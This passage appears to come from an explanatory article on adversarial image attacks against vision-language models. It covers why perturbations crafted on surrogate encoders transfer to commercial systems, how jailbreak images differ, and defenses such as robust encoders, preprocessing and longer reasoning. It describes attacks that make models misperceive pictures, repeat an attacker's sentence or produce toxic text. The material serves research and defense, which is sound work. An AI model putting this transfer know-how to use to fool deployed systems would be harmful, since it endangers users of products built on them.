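For example, let the surrogate represent a dog as $(1, 0)$, a truck as $(0, 1)$ and an altered picture of the dog as $(0.2, 0.9)$. A second encoder that rotates every vector a quarter turn clockwise represents them as $(0, -1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, -0.2)$. The altered dog is 0.22 from the truck in both. Gupta and colleagues argue that a random rotation ruins an attack because the attacker adds a fixed vector inside the network. Here the target is another picture, which each encoder maps to its own vector, so the attack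 only requires that the same pictures be close together in both encoders.

Training on captions could produce that agreement, because encoders that learn from similar collections of web images and captions learn to group pictures that people describe in similar words. But the encoders must also agree on altered pictures, which they weren't trained on. They would agree on those if they had learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between classifiers this way, though classifiers learn the patterns from class labels rather than captions.

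Several parts of this explanation have experimental support. Zhang and colleagues built attacks on encoders alone that changed the answers of complete commercial systems. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks on open VLMs act mainly through the image encoder, even when the attacker optimises the perturbation through the language model as well. They did not test transfer between models there, but the finding fits an explanation that starts from the encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested the effect of changing the encoder. LLaVA repeated the attacker's sentence whatever the picture showed when it used ordinary CLIP, but resisted the attack when it used TeCoA, an adversarially trained encoder, though its captions were then worse even for unaltered pictures.

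The role of shared training data in commercial systems is an inference. Zhang and colleagues did not know the architectures or weights of the systems they attacked, so they could not check whether the encoders resemble CLIP. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared ten image encoders on one photograph and found that they attended to noticeably different regions. This counts against the idea that all encoders process pictures in much the same way, though they could still produce similar representations of what a picture shows. Jia and colleagues also included DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, among their surrogates, so captions may not be the only source of that similarity. An experimenter could train several encoders on different image-caption collections, connect each to the same language model, and test whether attacks transfer less well between them as the collections differ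 more.

Visible content may explain some of the transfer. When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph and optimised it to match a phrase about a celebrity smoking, the result contained a recognisable figure and fragments of the words. They conclude that the attacks exploit concepts that models share, not the decision boundaries of one model. But that image did not have to stay close to a photograph, so it shows what the encoders respond to and not necessarily what a perturbation of 8/255 contains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations are not fully imperceptible and that attentive users might notice some of them. To the extent that the perturbations work by adding a faint figure or word, the attack is more like sticking a misleading label on an object than hiding a pattern in it.

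The comparison with jailbreak images also mixes two differences, what the images were for and how researchers built them. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their jailbreak images through complete VLMs, including the projector and the language model, whereas the misrecognition attacks used encoders alone. Either or both differences could explain the gap in transfer. Researchers could separate them by optimising a misrecognition image through one complete VLM and testing it on the others. Failure to transfer, as with jailbreak images, would implicate the construction method, while successful transfer would suggest that the aim matters more.

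### What has been tried against them

Since the weakness lies in perception, a more robust encoder is the obvious remedy. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA from the start with encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial training on images and captions. Under strong white-box attacks, its accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher on average than when robust encoders were fitted into an existing model. Adversarially training an ordinary LLaVA with its original, fragile encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. The robust models also produced much less toxic text in response to white-box jailbreak images, although they had not been trained against jailbreaks. This supports the view that both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness in the encoder, even if only one of them transfers easily.

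Preprocessing the image gave mixed results as a defense. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, strong random transformations raised ordinary models' accuracy under attack from almost zero to about that of robust models, but the attacker did not know about the transformations. Jia and colleagues tested milder filters against their own attack, on the easier set of 100 pairs. JPEG compression reduced the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of the six filters, a learned one, reduced it to 58.7%.

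*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps. OpenAI gave its o1 models the altered images from the Bard study, and they made fewer mistakes when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improved their results on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain was probably better recognition in general. The images were more than a year old and not designed to fool o1. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared OpenAI's results with those of small open VLMs that had adversarially trained encoders. The small models were more robust on these images, although they did no extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' attacks still worked on ChatGPT in its reasoning mode, as one would expect if the reasoning starts from an image that the model has already misperceived.

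Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and say they received no reply. Alex Robey, one of Hu's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM, in *When Images Fool AI Models*, that companies do a reasonable amount of safety testing before they release a chatbot. He worries that this testing may not anticipate the attacks that become possible once another company builds the model into a product such as a robot or self-driving car.
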